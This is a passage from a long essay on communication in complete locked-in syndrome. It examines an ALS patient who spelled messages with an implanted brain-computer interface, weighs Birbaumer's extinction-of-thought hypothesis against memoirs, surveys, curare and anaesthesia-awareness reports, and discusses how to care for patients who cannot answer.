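The patient has a variant of ALS that mainly attacks motor neurons in the spinal cord. After he could no longer use his eye-tracker, he expected to lose all eye movement and asked for another way to communicate, so his family contacted Chaudhary and Birbaumer.

From early 2018 the patient used a speller that read letters aloud and detected his answers with electrodes beside his eyes. Silvoni and colleagues report that he copied words correctly in seven of 14 sessions and wrote a meaningful sentence in five of nine sessions of free spelling. By February 2019 the eye signal had become too weak to use. EEG and near-infrared sensors didn't work for him either.

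He had agreed to an implant while he could still answer with his eyes. His wife and sister, who were legally responsible for him, gave written permission, and a family court judge visited him before allowing the operation. In March 2019 surgeons placed two 64-electrode arrays in the left side of his brain, one in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand and the other two centimetres away in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. A brain scan before the operation showed no atrophy, so the degeneration that may explain other failures in CLIS was not an obvious problem for him.

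### Eighty-six days of failure

The day after the operation, the team asked him questions with known answers and told him to reply with his eyes, as he used to. His cells fired no differently for "yes" than for "no". The team then asked him to attempt or imagine moving his hand, tongue or feet, and again found no consistent response. But when somebody else moved his right fingers, thumb or wrist, cells on both arrays reliably changed their firing, so the electrodes were working and sensations from his hand still reached his cortex.

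In *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, Birbaumer recalls the growing hopelessness of these weeks. He had thought his extinction hypothesis was long disproved by the four patients in the study the journal later retracted. Now he wondered if it was true after all, although this man had been cut off for only a few months.

If the team had stopped on day 85, the patient would have become one more person in CLIS who couldn't communicate. Because he had a healthy-looking brain with 128 electrodes in it, his failure would have seemed like strong evidence for extinction. His case therefore weakens the evidence from the seven earlier failures. He failed for almost three months with intact intentions and an implant, and the earlier patients used much less sensitive equipment.

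On day 86 the team switched to neurofeedback. They turned the firing of the patient's cells into a tone and asked him to change it. Birbaumer told him only to try "thinking", an instruction he says is deliberately vague so that patients can find their own strategy. The patient shifted the tone on his first attempt.

### Controlling the tone

The computer counted how often the cells near a chosen electrode fired, averaged this over the last second, and updated the tone four times a second. It first converted the firing rate to a number r between 0 and 1, using a lower and an upper limit that the researchers set for each electrode. If they used several electrodes, it averaged the results. The pitch was then:

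pitch = 120 + 360r hertz

For example, suppose the limits are 10 and 30 firings per second. At 10 or fewer the patient hears a tone of 120 hertz, at 20 he hears 300, and at 30 or more he hears 480, two octaves above the lowest tone. Some cells fire less when he tries to raise the pitch, and the computer reverses the scale for those.

In training, he heard a target tone at the top or bottom of the range and tried to match it. In some blocks, an extra sound signaled success. A high tone meant yes and a low tone meant no. In one example from Chaudhary and colleagues, r had to rise above 0.7 (372 hertz) or fall below 0.3 (228 hertz). For spelling, he usually had to hold the tone in the high or low range for half a second.

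He first matched a target on day 98 and began choosing letters on day 106. The speller had the same layout as the one he had operated with his eyes. A synthetic voice named groups of letters by colour, then read out the letters in the group he chose. He had to confirm each choice. The yellow group held E, A, D, C, B and F. If the voice read them in that order, choosing D took six decisions: accept yellow, confirm it, reject E, reject A, accept D and confirm it.

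Someone who gets 90 per cent of such decisions right will get six in a row right 53 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent accuracy, that falls to 26 per cent. The confirmation steps and a delete option let him fix some mistakes, but a small loss of control could still turn a sentence into gibberish.

### What he wrote

On the first three days of spelling, the team asked him to copy words, and he correctly spelled his own name, his wife's and his son's. On day 107 he used free spelling to thank Birbaumer and the team. Many of his later messages were about his care. He also asked for goulash soup, a head massage from his mother, and beer through his feeding tube. He invited his four-year-old son to watch *Robin Hood* with him.

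Some messages show planning especially clearly. On day 295 he wrote "tell alessandro i need to save edit and delete whole phrases". Alessandro Tonin was one of the researchers. At the patient's average speed, the 60 characters would have taken almost an hour. He wrote in English because Tonin and Chaudhary weren't native German speakers. On day 461 he gave a standing instruction about his bed, "when visitors are here, head position always very high". The next day he wished for a new bed and "that tomorrow I come with you for barbecue".

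To write any of these sentences, he had to want something, keep it in mind while he chose each letter, and expect another person to act on it later. He also set the goal himself. A patient who imagines moving a hand when told to shows much less goal-directed thought.

Communication was slow and unreliable, though. Chaudhary and colleagues report on 135 days of sessions between days 106 and 462. On 28 of them, he controlled the tone too poorly to try spelling. He tried on the other 107 and produced intelligible text on 44 of them. On those days he wrote 5,747 characters in 5,338 minutes, or 1.08 characters a minute, which averages about two lines of print in two hours each day.

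The speller was already hard for him to use before CLIS: he wrote a meaningful sentence in only five of nine sessions while he could still control his eyes. The 63 days without intelligible text may therefore not be a sign of fading thought. Silvoni and colleagues mention drowsiness, fatigue and a shortened attention span as possible reasons for the bad days.

### Checking the numbers

The study's most impressive figure is 86.6 per cent, the share of trials (4,936 of 5,700) in which he matched the target tone. These trials come from the 281 training blocks just before spelling, and the team usually let him spell only after a block with at least 80 per cent correct. The figure therefore describes his control when it was good, and his average must have been lower.

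This selection can inflate the average accuracy. A patient who gets 75 per cent of trials right in the long run will sometimes get 16 or more right in a block of 20, and those blocks alone average 84 per cent. The team didn't apply the rule strictly, since 17.1 per cent of the last blocks before spelling fell below 80 per cent, but most blocks had to pass it.

The patient clearly had some control over the tone, because selection can't explain the whole result. Someone guessing would reach 16 out of 20 about once in 170 sessions, or about seven times in the 1,176 feedback sessions the team ran, but the patient did so more than 200 times.

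The spelling is harder to judge because it needed interpretation. Chaudhary and colleagues write that three observers independently rated the text, and their methods section identifies the observers as Chaudhary and two coauthors. Messages with spelling mistakes counted as intelligible if the family or the experimenter agreed on what they meant. For example, "kop?f immerlqz gerad" was read as "head always straight". Anyone who knows German will probably agree with that reading, but a hopeful rater could find words in strings that an outsider would consider meaningless.

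Chance can't have produced the longer messages. The speller had 30 options, so a random sequence would match a given five-letter word about once in 24 million attempts. The text was also more intelligible after blocks in which he had controlled the tone well. That correlation was weak, at 0.28, but it would be surprising if the raters had been reading meaning into random letters. This leaves the count of 44 days in doubt. Most of that doubt would be easy to remove by having German speakers who have never met him rate the strings from all 107 days, without knowing how well he had controlled the tone.

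The 2022 and 2024 publications give his first sentence in slightly different forms. In the 2022 version, he thanks "Niels and his birbaumer". Silvoni and colleagues replace the last word with "birbäumchen", his nickname for Birbaumer, and in *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* he thanks "Birbäumchen" and his team. The differences hardly change the meaning, but they are a reason to check the original logs. Researchers can do this independently because Chaudhary and colleagues, unlike the 2017 team, made the firing rates and event logs public, although they lost the data from one training session and one spelling session.

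Another worry is that he may not have been completely paralysed, since his eye signals still differed faintly between "yes" and "no". But the hypothesis is about thoughts that stop having effects, and an eye movement that nobody can detect doesn't get a patient help. The remaining movement matters more if the strong form of ideomotor theory is right, because he might have felt his eyes move, and that sensation could have helped preserve the idea of moving them.

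### Does he refute the hypothesis?

Birbaumer would have counted the claim as refuted if someone already in CLIS learned to communicate with a new BCI through operant conditioning. The patient was in CLIS by the usual working definition, since his family and carers had no reliable way to communicate with him. He had never controlled a tone with his brain cells before. He already knew the letter groups and was used to answering yes or no, which made spelling easier, but neither could have taught him to change his firing rate.

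It's less certain how much he learned through reward. He changed the tone on his first attempt, so he may already have had the ability. The researchers also looked for electrodes that responded differently to high and low targets and adjusted the settings throughout the day, so some of the progress between days 86 and 98 may have come from a better choice of electrodes. To measure his learning alone, they would have had to keep the electrodes and settings fixed. His spelling speed showed no clear trend over the following year.

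Silvoni and colleagues argue that he did learn a new skill. With the eye speller, he had waited three to ten seconds for the effect of his answer, whereas the tone changed within a quarter of a second. They also describe the progression from plain feedback to rewarded feedback to spelling as a kind of shaping, as in the experiments with Miller's rats. They concede that nobody knows what he thought of to change the tone, and that he may have imagined moving his eyes. Birbaumer recalls in his review that the patient spelled his first sentence on the same day he first controlled the tone. In the original study the two were three weeks apart, so the learning was slower than the review suggests and there was more time for practice.

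On balance, the case meets the condition as Birbaumer and his colleagues stated it. Someone could still doubt that the patient learned through reward, but it's much harder to doubt that he had intentions, because even an ability he had all along would have been useless to him unless he wanted to say something.

The failed sessions before day 86 strengthen the case. For almost three months, researchers kept asking him to signal, and his attempts failed. If failure extinguishes the intention to communicate, these sessions should have weakened his, yet he was still willing to try something new and succeeded at once.

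The case provides little evidence about very long paralysis, because the patient had been without reliable communication for only about four months when he learned to control the tone. At ten failed attempts a day, he would have failed about 1,200 times by then. Under the error-correction rule, a learning rate of 0.01 would have reduced his readiness to try almost to zero, but a rate of 0.001 would have left it at 0.3. The case is therefore strong evidence against fast extinction, but it doesn't rule out extinction over several years.

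His time in hospital provides another small test. He was there for unrelated reasons from day 120 to day 145 and had no sessions. The team tried the speller again on day 148, and by day 161 he was giving instructions about his head. Twenty-five days without the BCI evidently did no lasting harm. But an extinguished response would also be expected to recover quickly after a few weeks, so only a much longer gap could challenge the hypothesis.

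One part of the case fits Birbaumer's theory. Imagined hand movements produced no consistent signal, although the same brain region still responded when someone else moved the patient's hand. Perhaps the idea of moving the hand had faded because it no longer had any effect, while the patient could still learn responses that worked. But the disease may also have damaged the cells that carry out such commands, or the electrodes may have missed them. Even if Birbaumer is right about the hand, the patient had lost only particular ideas of movement and still had goals.

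### The 2024 reformulation

Birbaumer published two responses to the case in 2024. In *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* he calls the case the "final proof" that a person in CLIS can communicate, and writes that the extinction of thinking "does not take place". But later in the article he assumes that people who go several years without communication partly lose their thinking and imagination. He adds that a few patients who had answered yes-or-no questions for years never learned to choose letters. This failure is weak evidence of extinction, because some of the evidence for their yes-or-no answers comes from the retracted study, and choosing letters takes many more correct decisions than answering one question.

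The second response was the retrospective by Silvoni and colleagues, with Birbaumer as last author. They examined the published messages for signs of what the patient could still do, and collected no new data. He remembered an album he had heard before, knew the position of his head and hand, and suggested improvements to the software. They infer that his language, memory and planning were working well, which is reasonable. Their inference that particular brain regions, including the hippocampus, were intact is more speculative because he had only a structural scan and no standardized cognitive tests.

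They also overstate how long he had been paralysed. They write that he had been in CLIS for more than a year by the message of day 295, but by their own dates it was ten to eleven months. The messages about the visitors and the barbecue did come after the first year. But the important period for the hypothesis is the four months before he could control the tone, because after that his thoughts had effects again.

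Silvoni and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis needs reformulating. They write that the length of paralysis and the lack of reward "might not be the only determinants" of extinction, and they want to add psychosocial causes to the physiological ones. They think the patient may have succeeded partly because his family, carers and researchers supported him well. They also mention his healthy brain scan, the short time in CLIS, the familiar speller, the high-quality signal from the implant, and a tendency of people in difficult circumstances to pay more attention to good things than bad. They say examining the psychosocial causes is beyond their article's scope.

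Social support could plausibly help preserve goal-directed thought. A patient whose wife talks to him and whose son plays at his feet has more to think about, and more reason to make an effort, than one who lies alone. But it's unclear how this fits the original theory, because a completely paralysed patient can't bring about his family's affection by trying. If company protects goal-directed thought before he has learned to use a BCI, it must do so some other way, such as by relieving depression or keeping him awake during the day. The theory would then be about isolation as much as about learning from consequences.

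### Can the new version be tested?

The reformulated hypothesis can explain almost any result. It can attribute a patient's success to a supportive family or to paralysis too short for extinction, and a patient's failure to extinction. Birbaumer also writes that BCI communication is "unthinkable" unless the researchers become a trusted part of the family, and that a neutral attitude prevents success. If an independent team found nothing, a defender of the hypothesis could therefore always say that the team hadn't been close enough to the patient.

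A test can be fair and still involve people the patient trusts. Relatives or familiar researchers could look after the patient and the equipment while a computer chose the questions and people elsewhere scored the answers. A similar arrangement was already technically possible in this case, since during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic the patient's wife connected the hardware at home and the researchers ran the sessions remotely.

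The hypothesis would also need a time limit. Its defenders could predict, for instance, that nobody who has spent two years in CLIS without communicating will learn to control a tone within 50 hours of training, even with good hearing, a healthy brain scan and a devoted family. One clear success would refute that prediction. Failures would still be hard to interpret, but less so than in 2008, because we now know at least one person in CLIS could learn the task.

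Testing the psychosocial part would take many more patients. Suppose 80 per cent of well-supported patients learn to use an implant and only 40 per cent of poorly supported ones do. To have a good chance of detecting even this large difference, researchers would need at least 20 patients in each group. They couldn't ethically assign anyone to poor support, so they'd have to compare families whose support already differed, and families with more money or time might also get better medical care. With single patients, researchers can at most record the support, the state of the brain and the time without communication, and do so before training begins, so that nobody can choose an explanation afterwards to fit the result.

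### Newer implants and Casey Harrell

*Advancements in the application of brain-computer interfaces based on different paradigms*, a late 2025 review, evidently still uses this case as its example of an implant in CLIS. It refers to "patients", although Chaudhary and colleagues had only one. Much of the recent progress has involved people who can still move a little. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* (2026) describes one person with severely slurred speech who controlled a computer with six spoken commands for three months without recalibration of the implant.

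Another of these people is Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old American with ALS. He is the speech-implant user whom Silvoni and colleagues excluded because he could still move his eyes and neck. Cassella (2026), in *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice*, reports that Harrell communicates at about 56 words a minute. Over nearly two years he has used the system for more than 3,800 hours and produced almost two million words. He works full time. The accuracy figure in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) comes from controlled tests. This is a single case, and Nature Asia (2026) notes that the carers need some training and that accuracy in natural conversation needs to improve.

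Harrell communicates about 300 times faster than the German patient in CLIS, counting six characters to a word, including the space. The two systems do very different things, so this gap does not show that complete paralysis had destroyed most of the German patient's ability to form intentions. Harrell's implant decodes the neural activity of attempted speech (UC Davis Health, 2026), and he can see the words on a screen and select buttons with his gaze. The German patient had to listen to groups of letters and answer yes or no to each, which would be slow for anyone. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the low speed mainly to this reliance on sound.

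They also used very little of the signal. Only one to four electrodes controlled the speller, and the useful ones were all in the supplementary motor area. After this method worked, the team didn't switch to a decoder that combined many electrodes, partly because they feared that such a large change might make him lose control of the speller. So nobody knows how fast he could have learned to spell, or whether electrodes in the speech area would have worked better.

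Chaudhary and colleagues do report one striking biological difference: they found very few cells that their patient could control at will. They suggest that the disease or the long absence of movement and sensation had affected the cells. Harrell can still try to speak and produce some sound, so his attempts have effects even without the implant. Under both explanations, he should therefore have more usable cells.

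Researchers could learn more by following people with speech implants as their remaining movement disappears. If one of them kept talking through the implant after losing all movement, the result would be as ambiguous as the success of the woman Okahara and colleagues followed into CLIS. A failure would be more informative if the electrodes still worked, brain scans showed no new damage and the person remained awake. Losing the sensations of movement might then itself have disrupted the person's attempts to speak, which had produced words until that point.

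## What people who lived through paralysis report

People who regain a way to communicate can say what they thought about while nobody could understand them. Their accounts matter more for Birbaumer's hypothesis the less they could affect other people at the time, so even a rich memoir by someone who could blink in code is weak evidence against it.

### Locked in but able to signal

Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, could move little besides his left eyelid after a brainstem stroke in 1995. He dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, to an assistant who recited the alphabet, starting with the most common letters, until he blinked to choose one. Before she arrived each day, he composed a passage in his head, revised it and memorized it.

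Bauby also describes losing interest in his former life. He cried on his first trip back to Paris but was unmoved on a second trip a few months later. The New Atlantis' *Locked In* quotes him as saying, "Nothing was missing, except me. I was elsewhere." Birbaumer's theory could explain this, because Bauby's wishes about his old life no longer had any effect, while his wish to write a book did. But grief could also have caused the change.

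Nick Chisholm, a New Zealander, had several brainstem strokes after an injury in a rugby match in July 2000. *Locked in Syndrome, PVS and Ethics at the End of Life* (Gillett and Chisholm, 2007) includes passages from his memoir. He spells by staring at letters on a transparent board while someone on the other side guesses each one. He rates his mind and memory at 100 per cent and complains that this method makes sarcasm almost impossible. In 2001 a neurologist told him he would never improve further, but he kept exercising in a public gym. He is glad to be alive most of the time, but sometimes wishes he had died in the ambulance.

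For about four months Chisholm couldn't use a call bell, so he had no way to get anyone's attention if he was in pain. The German patient with the implant had been in CLIS for about as long when he first controlled the tone. Chisholm's isolation was probably less complete, because someone watching his eyes at his bedside could have seen him respond.

Tony Nicklinson, a British man who became locked in after a stroke in Athens in 2005, was miserable but could still pursue a complicated aim for years. The NESS (2010), a science blog, quotes him as saying that he wasn't grateful to the doctors who saved his life. *Two men plead with judges to let doctors end their life legally* (Dyer, 2012) reports that he asked the High Court in London to rule that a doctor who ended his life at his request could use necessity as a defence against a murder charge.

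### What the surveys found

For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent questionnaires to 168 members of the French association for locked-in syndrome. Respondents rated their lives from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before the stroke. Ninety-one people (54 per cent) replied, and 65 of them gave enough information to analyse. Of these, 47 (72 per cent) gave a rating of zero or higher, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

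The share of the 168 people who were happy could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if all 103 people missing from the analysis were unhappy, to 89 per cent, if they were all happy. Bruno and colleagues think most of the likely biases make the group look happier than it was. For example, people in more pain were less likely to answer the questions about well-being.

Some answers also complicate the picture of contentment. Only 21 per cent of respondents spent most of the day on activities they considered important. Half of the happy respondents didn't want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. But only four of the 59 people who answered the question about euthanasia wanted it.

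People who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. Bruno and colleagues suggest that happy patients have adjusted their needs and values, while unhappy ones can't let go of those from their previous life. If so, losing some goals may be part of recovering from the shock of paralysis, and an observer could mistake it for goal-directed thought starting to die out. Bruno and colleagues also suggest that long-term survivors may be happier because unhappy patients die sooner.

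Nizzi, Demertzi and colleagues (2012), in *From armchair to wheelchair*, asked whether locked-in people still felt like themselves. They too sent questionnaires to 168 members of the French association, got 53 back (32 per cent) and could use 44. For comparison, 20 medical professionals answered as they imagined they would if they were locked in. The questionnaire had 15 statements, each scored from −2 to +2, and a positive total meant that the person felt like the same person as before.

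On a scale from −30 to +30, the patients averaged +3 and the professionals −1. Both averages are close to the middle, and individual scores varied so much that the groups overlapped heavily. The clearest difference was in how meaningful the patients found their lives, which the professionals underestimated. Researchers approached members of the same association for both surveys, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

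These respondents' condition was also very different from CLIS. All 65 people in Bruno's analysis had become locked in through a brainstem stroke or bleed, a median of eight years earlier. Since then, 55 per cent had recovered some speech and 70 per cent some limb movement. Nizzi and colleagues state that a survey like theirs is currently impossible in CLIS.

### Aware without anyone noticing

People who can move but whose movements nobody understands are a better test of the hypothesis, because their signals have almost no effect. Longreads' *Life with Locked-In Syndrome* (2026) summarizes a journalist's conversations with three such people from Britain. One of them, Bram, heard his father plead with doctors not to give up on him and realized that he had to make contact, but he could only open his eyes. When a doctor finally noticed, he read out street names and asked Bram to open his eyes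 when he heard his own. Bram did so at "American Road", where he lived.

Bram formed this intention before anyone had responded to him, but he may not have been cut off for long. Julia Tavalaro, an American woman who had two strokes in 1966, was cut off for years. *Look Up for Yes*, the memoir she wrote with the poet Richard Tayson, describes her memories of life before the strokes and her anger at how the staff treated her. According to *Locked Out*, staff on her ward called her "the vegetable" for more than six years. A speech therapist eventually found that she could answer questions by looking up, so six years of failed signals had not destroyed her ability to communicate with her eyes.

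Martin Pistorius, a South African, fell ill at 12 and lost the ability to move and speak. Snopes quotes him as saying that he began to wake up about two years into a vegetative state, in which a patient has periods of wakefulness but shows no awareness. ZME Science (2015) reports that nobody noticed when he started making small movements. Most accounts put the whole period at about 12 years, so he may have been at least partly aware for ten of them before anybody realised.

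His account includes a period that sounds like what Birbaumer predicted. "I reached a point where I essentially gave up," he says in The Fiji Times' *Ghost boy’s tale*. He taught himself to disengage from his thoughts. The Christian Science Monitor's *12 years invisible* quotes him describing this state: "You don't really think about anything. You simply exist."

Pistorius then began to think more actively again. He hated the children's programme *Barney*, which his carers made him watch for hours, and learned to tell the time by following the sunlight and shadows across the room. The Independent's *Ghost boy Martin Pistorius who suffered mysterious virtual coma for 12 years* quotes him as saying that he did this to get through to the moment when someone would lift him out of his wheelchair and his aches would ease for a while. He could not make that moment come sooner, but knowing when it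 would come helped him bear the wait.

Pistorius describes not thinking as a way to cope. If it hurt to think about his situation, then turning away from his thoughts brought relief, a consequence he could produce without moving. A person who stops thinking about rescue for this reason has learned from consequences, and still has at least the goal of feeling less pain. Such a person differs from someone who loses their goals because nothing they do has any effect.

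His case also tests slower rates of extinction than the German patient's could. Suppose Pistorius failed to get a response ten times a day for ten years. Even a learning rate of 0.001 would reduce his readiness to try to practically zero under the error-correction rule from earlier. If he tried less often as he became discouraged, his readiness would still fall to about 0.03, or two attempts a week. This second version fits his story fairly well. He may seldom have tried to contact anyone, but he still could and still wanted to when someone finally looked.

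Birbaumer could point out that Pistorius was recovering physically. If his movements returned first, he would have felt his actions have effects again, which might have revived his thinking. Miller (2015) reports in *Trapped in His Body for 12 Years, a Man Breaks Free* that Pistorius's thinking revived before his body improved, but nobody recorded the order at the time. We also don't know what his illness had done to his brain. The period in which he "simply existed" may have been a stage of recovery from a vegetative state, which he may have later interpreted as giving up.

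### Rom Houben and facilitated communication

The story of Rom Houben, a Belgian, would seem to be even better evidence against extinction. He was in a car crash in 1983, and for 23 years doctors believed he was in a vegetative state. The neurologist Steven Laureys then examined him and found signs that he was conscious. In 2009 news media around the world reported messages in which Houben described his years of isolation and his dreams of a better life. He had apparently typed them on a touchscreen while a speech therapist supported his hand.

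In this method, called facilitated communication, the facilitator is supposed to steady the hand while the disabled person chooses the letters. In controlled tests, researchers show the two of them different pictures or ask about something only the disabled person has seen. The typed answers then usually match what the facilitator knows. Most facilitators are sincere and don't notice that they are guiding the hand. According to ideomotor theory, this can happen because a facilitator who expects a letter thinks of the finger reaching it, and that thought starts the movement.

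Laureys later tested Houben in this way. His team showed Houben objects and words while the therapist was out of the room, then brought her back and asked him to type what he had seen, but he couldn't. The messages are therefore not evidence of what Houben thought during those 23 years. The failure doesn't show that he was unconscious, because Laureys had used other tests to find that he was conscious.

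The accounts of Bauby and Chisholm are more reliable because each man selected the letters with his own eyes or eyelid. An assistant might still finish a word wrongly, but the patient can reject the guess. Pistorius now operates a computer himself. The two surveys are somewhat more vulnerable to influence because every patient needed a caregiver's help to answer. The researchers asked helpers not to influence the answers, but a locked-in woman may hesitate to tell the husband filling in her form that she is unhappy.

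The same problem can arise without a touchscreen. In the case Bublitz and colleagues describe, nurses took a woman's flickering eyelids as a sign of her will to live. They may have been right, but they couldn't tell her wishes from their own hopes unless she could use the same signals to answer questions whose answers they didn't know.

### Total paralysis that ended

Some people have briefly lost all movement and then recovered. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith and three colleagues published an experiment on Smith himself. Surgeons had begun to use curare to relax patients' muscles, and doctors disagreed about whether it also dulled consciousness. Smith took about two and a half times the dose that stops a person's breathing, while his colleagues ventilated him. He answered their questions using the muscles he could still move, until he was completely paralysed.

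When the drug wore off, Smith said he had been clearly conscious throughout, and he could describe what his colleagues had said and done. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that thinking needs muscles to move, even slightly, from moment to moment. The psychologist John Watson had proposed a theory of this kind, in which thinking is mostly silent speech made of tiny movements of the throat and tongue. Washburn's motto, which Birbaumer quotes in his review, is also hard to reconcile with Smith's report.

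But Smith was completely paralysed for less than an hour, and he knew that his colleagues would help him. He was supposed to notice what happened and report it later, so he could reasonably expect his thoughts to have an effect that same afternoon. Extinction could not have begun in such a short time or under those conditions. His experience is more relevant to the paralysed rats, which received related drugs. Smith's report suggests that if an animal on curare can't learn from rewards, it isn't because the drug has made it unconscious.

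Surgical patients sometimes go through something similar by accident, when they get enough of a paralysing drug but too little anaesthetic. In a large audit of British and Irish hospitals, published in 2014, about one patient in 19,000 reported having been aware during general anaesthesia, and about one in 8,000 when the anaesthetist had used a paralysing drug. Many of these patients had tried desperately to move or call out, so they still wanted to signal, but most of the episodes lasted less than five minutes.

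Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome can keep a person completely paralysed for days or weeks, and occasionally for months. Patients who recover often remember conversations at the bedside and being frustrated that they couldn't answer. Many also describe vivid dreams, hallucinations or delusions. Valérie Cochen and colleagues reported in 2005 that 31 per cent of 139 intensive care patients with the syndrome had such disturbances, compared with 16 per cent of 55 intensive care patients without it. Most of the patients with the syndrome could still move a little, and the disease also disrupts dreaming sleep, so we can't attribute the disturbances to paralysis alone. But they do show that a paralysed person's thinking can become disordered without dying out.

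Strokes can also leave people almost entirely unable to communicate for a few weeks. Kate Allatt had a stroke in February 2010, when she was 39. Her *Maximising patient outcomes after locked-in syndrome* describes nine weeks in intensive care and waking up unable even to blink to show that she was aware. She remembers pain, fear of dying and boredom. People get bored when they want to do something and can't, so someone whose goals had faded should suffer less from boredom.

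Chisholm had a similar experience at the beginning of his illness. He couldn't open his eyes or breathe by himself, but he heard doctors tell his mother that he would die.

In all these reports, people went on wanting and planning through minutes, days or weeks of total paralysis. ALS patients in CLIS may be paralysed for years, with no recovery to expect. Smith's hour is less than 0.01 per cent of two years, and nine weeks is about 9 per cent. These cases are therefore too short to count against the claim that goal-directed thought dies out slowly.

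### Memory, co-authors and survivors

Most of these people described their thoughts years later, with no way to check their recollections. Periods when someone hardly thought leave little to remember, so memoirs probably understate how long they lasted. But a lack of memories doesn't prove that a person wasn't thinking. In some studies of anaesthesia, doctors put a tight cuff on one arm to keep the paralysing drug out of the hand. Some patients squeezed the doctor's fingers when asked, but remembered nothing about it afterwards.

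Many of the books also had a second writer. Pistorius wrote *Ghost Boy* with Megan Lloyd Davies, and Tavalaro wrote hers with Tayson. A co-author may choose scenes and smooth the order of events without inventing anything. A despairing patient who decides to take back control and then recovers makes a better story than one whose mood rose and fell for no clear reason. Pistorius had also told his story to newspapers and on television for years by the time of the best-known interviews, and people tend to remember their last telling of an event. I would therefore trust his report that he gave up for a while more than his account of when or why that changed.

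Only people who regained a way to communicate can write a memoir. If years of isolation permanently ended goal-directed thought in nine out of ten people, all the memoirs would come from the remaining tenth. Memoirs can therefore show that this loss isn't inevitable, but not how common it is. Even researchers who look for everyone in a group often have to rely on other people's impressions. For *Impairment, activity, participation, life satisfaction, and survival in persons with locked-in syndrome* (2003), researchers tried to trace 29 locked-in people 11 years after an earlier study. Sixteen had died. The researchers interviewed one patient by telephone, and the caregivers of 11 others.

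### Caring for people who cannot answer

Many healthy people assume they wouldn't want to live with locked-in syndrome (LIS). In *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end-of-life issues*, 75 per cent of 3,332 conference attendees opposed withdrawing treatment from locked-in patients, but 56 per cent wouldn't want doctors to keep them alive in that condition. *Locked Out* cites interviews with 154 German neurologists, of whom 10 per cent thought doctors should always limit life-sustaining treatment in LIS and another 81 per cent thought they should in some circumstances. The patients' own ratings are a good reason to distrust outsiders' guesses about life in LIS.

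These reports give much less reason for optimism about CLIS. Locked-in people adapt partly by talking to their families and finding new things to do, and *Locked Out* reports that several studies found communication essential to their well-being. People in CLIS have lost the ability to communicate, which seems to matter most. *Locked Out* also cited the positive answers in the 2017 study as encouraging, but that study has been retracted and can no longer count as evidence. The implanted patient's messages are evidence about only one man, who had regained a way to communicate.

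Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, discusses people who can follow instructions in a brain scanner but show no response at the bedside. Graham argues that anyone who claims such patients would be better off dead has to prove it, because death is normally a harm and healthy people misjudge disability by focusing on what they would lose and underestimating how well they would adapt. This is a good argument against confident pessimism. But Graham also asks us to assume that letting these patients die is the worst possible outcome until we have evidence to the contrary. Someone who thinks years of unrelieved pain could be worse than death has no reason to accept that assumption.

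Much of what carers can do doesn't depend on who is right. They can speak to the patient directly and discuss bad news elsewhere. Chisholm heard his doctors predict his death, and Pistorius heard his mother tell him she hoped he would die. Carers can also say what time it is, what they are about to do and when they will be back. Pistorius had no clock in sight and had to work out the time from shadows on the floor. Relatives can tell carers which music or programmes the patient used to enjoy or hate.

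Patients can suffer even if they no longer have goals, so their pain still needs attention. *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* found that about half of its 51 patients were in pain, and that most of those hadn't told the staff. Patients with complete locked-in syndrome have no way to tell them. Staff therefore need to check regularly for likely causes of pain, such as a bad position or a full bladder, and treat them.

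Doctors should also take relatives seriously when they think a patient is aware. The same French survey cites earlier findings that relatives were the first to recognise locked-in syndrome in 55 per cent of cases, and physicians in 23 per cent. Houben's case shows that helpers can be wrong, and relatives can be too, but a doctor can check their impression by asking the patient a few questions, as Bram's doctor did. If the patient fails, it makes sense to try again on other days, because a person who has given up, as Pistorius did for a time, might start responding months later.

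Decisions about life support are harder. Bruno and colleagues recommend waiting before acting on a newly locked-in patient's request to die, because well-being may take up to a year to settle. This is sensible after a stroke, but someone with ALS who is losing control of their eyes could enter CLIS during the wait, with their last request unanswered. Doctors need to ask about life support well before then, and more than once. They should also agree with the patient on what to do if the remaining signals become too faint to read.

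## Unresponsive patients who follow instructions in a brain scanner

Researchers can use brain scanners to look for intentions in people who have never regained a way to communicate, including some survivors of severe brain injury. These survivors open their eyes during the day but never reply to anyone. If some of them are aware, nothing they have tried to say or do since the injury has had any visible effect, sometimes for years. By Birbaumer's reasoning, their goal-directed thought should be dying out too.

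Unlike patients in a vegetative state, those in a minimally conscious state show some signs of awareness. These signs come and go, but examiners can reproduce them. For example, a patient may follow a moving mirror with her eyes but never squeeze a hand when asked.

Liberati and Birbaumer (2012), in *Using brain–computer interfaces to overcome the extinction of goal-directed thinking*, extend the hypothesis to minimally conscious patients. They argue that goal-directed thinking may go extinct because these patients don't move and because their responses, whether visible or hidden, have fewer consequences. As a remedy, they suggest BCIs that patients operate by imagining movements or places. This can only help someone whose goal-directed thinking has partly survived, because imagining something on purpose requires an intention. Minimally conscious patients are also less cut off than people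 in CLIS, since a woman who turns her eyes towards her daughter, for example, may get a smile and a few words back.

### Imagining tennis

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues published a one-page report on a 23-year-old woman who still met the criteria for a vegetative state five months after a traffic accident. They put her in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood oxygen throughout the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds at a time, with rests in between. In other trials they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her home.

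In healthy people, imagining playing tennis activates the supplementary motor area, while imagining walking through their home activates regions involved in processing places and routes, such as the parahippocampal gyrus. The woman's brain showed the same two patterns, each after the matching instruction. Owen and colleagues concluded that she had decided to cooperate and was undoubtedly aware.

The neurologist Lionel Naccache, quoted in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, warned that most other vegetative patients might be very different from the woman who followed instructions in the scanner, because she had few brain lesions for a patient in that state. Her motor pathways were intact, so he also asked why she never moved on purpose if she was conscious.

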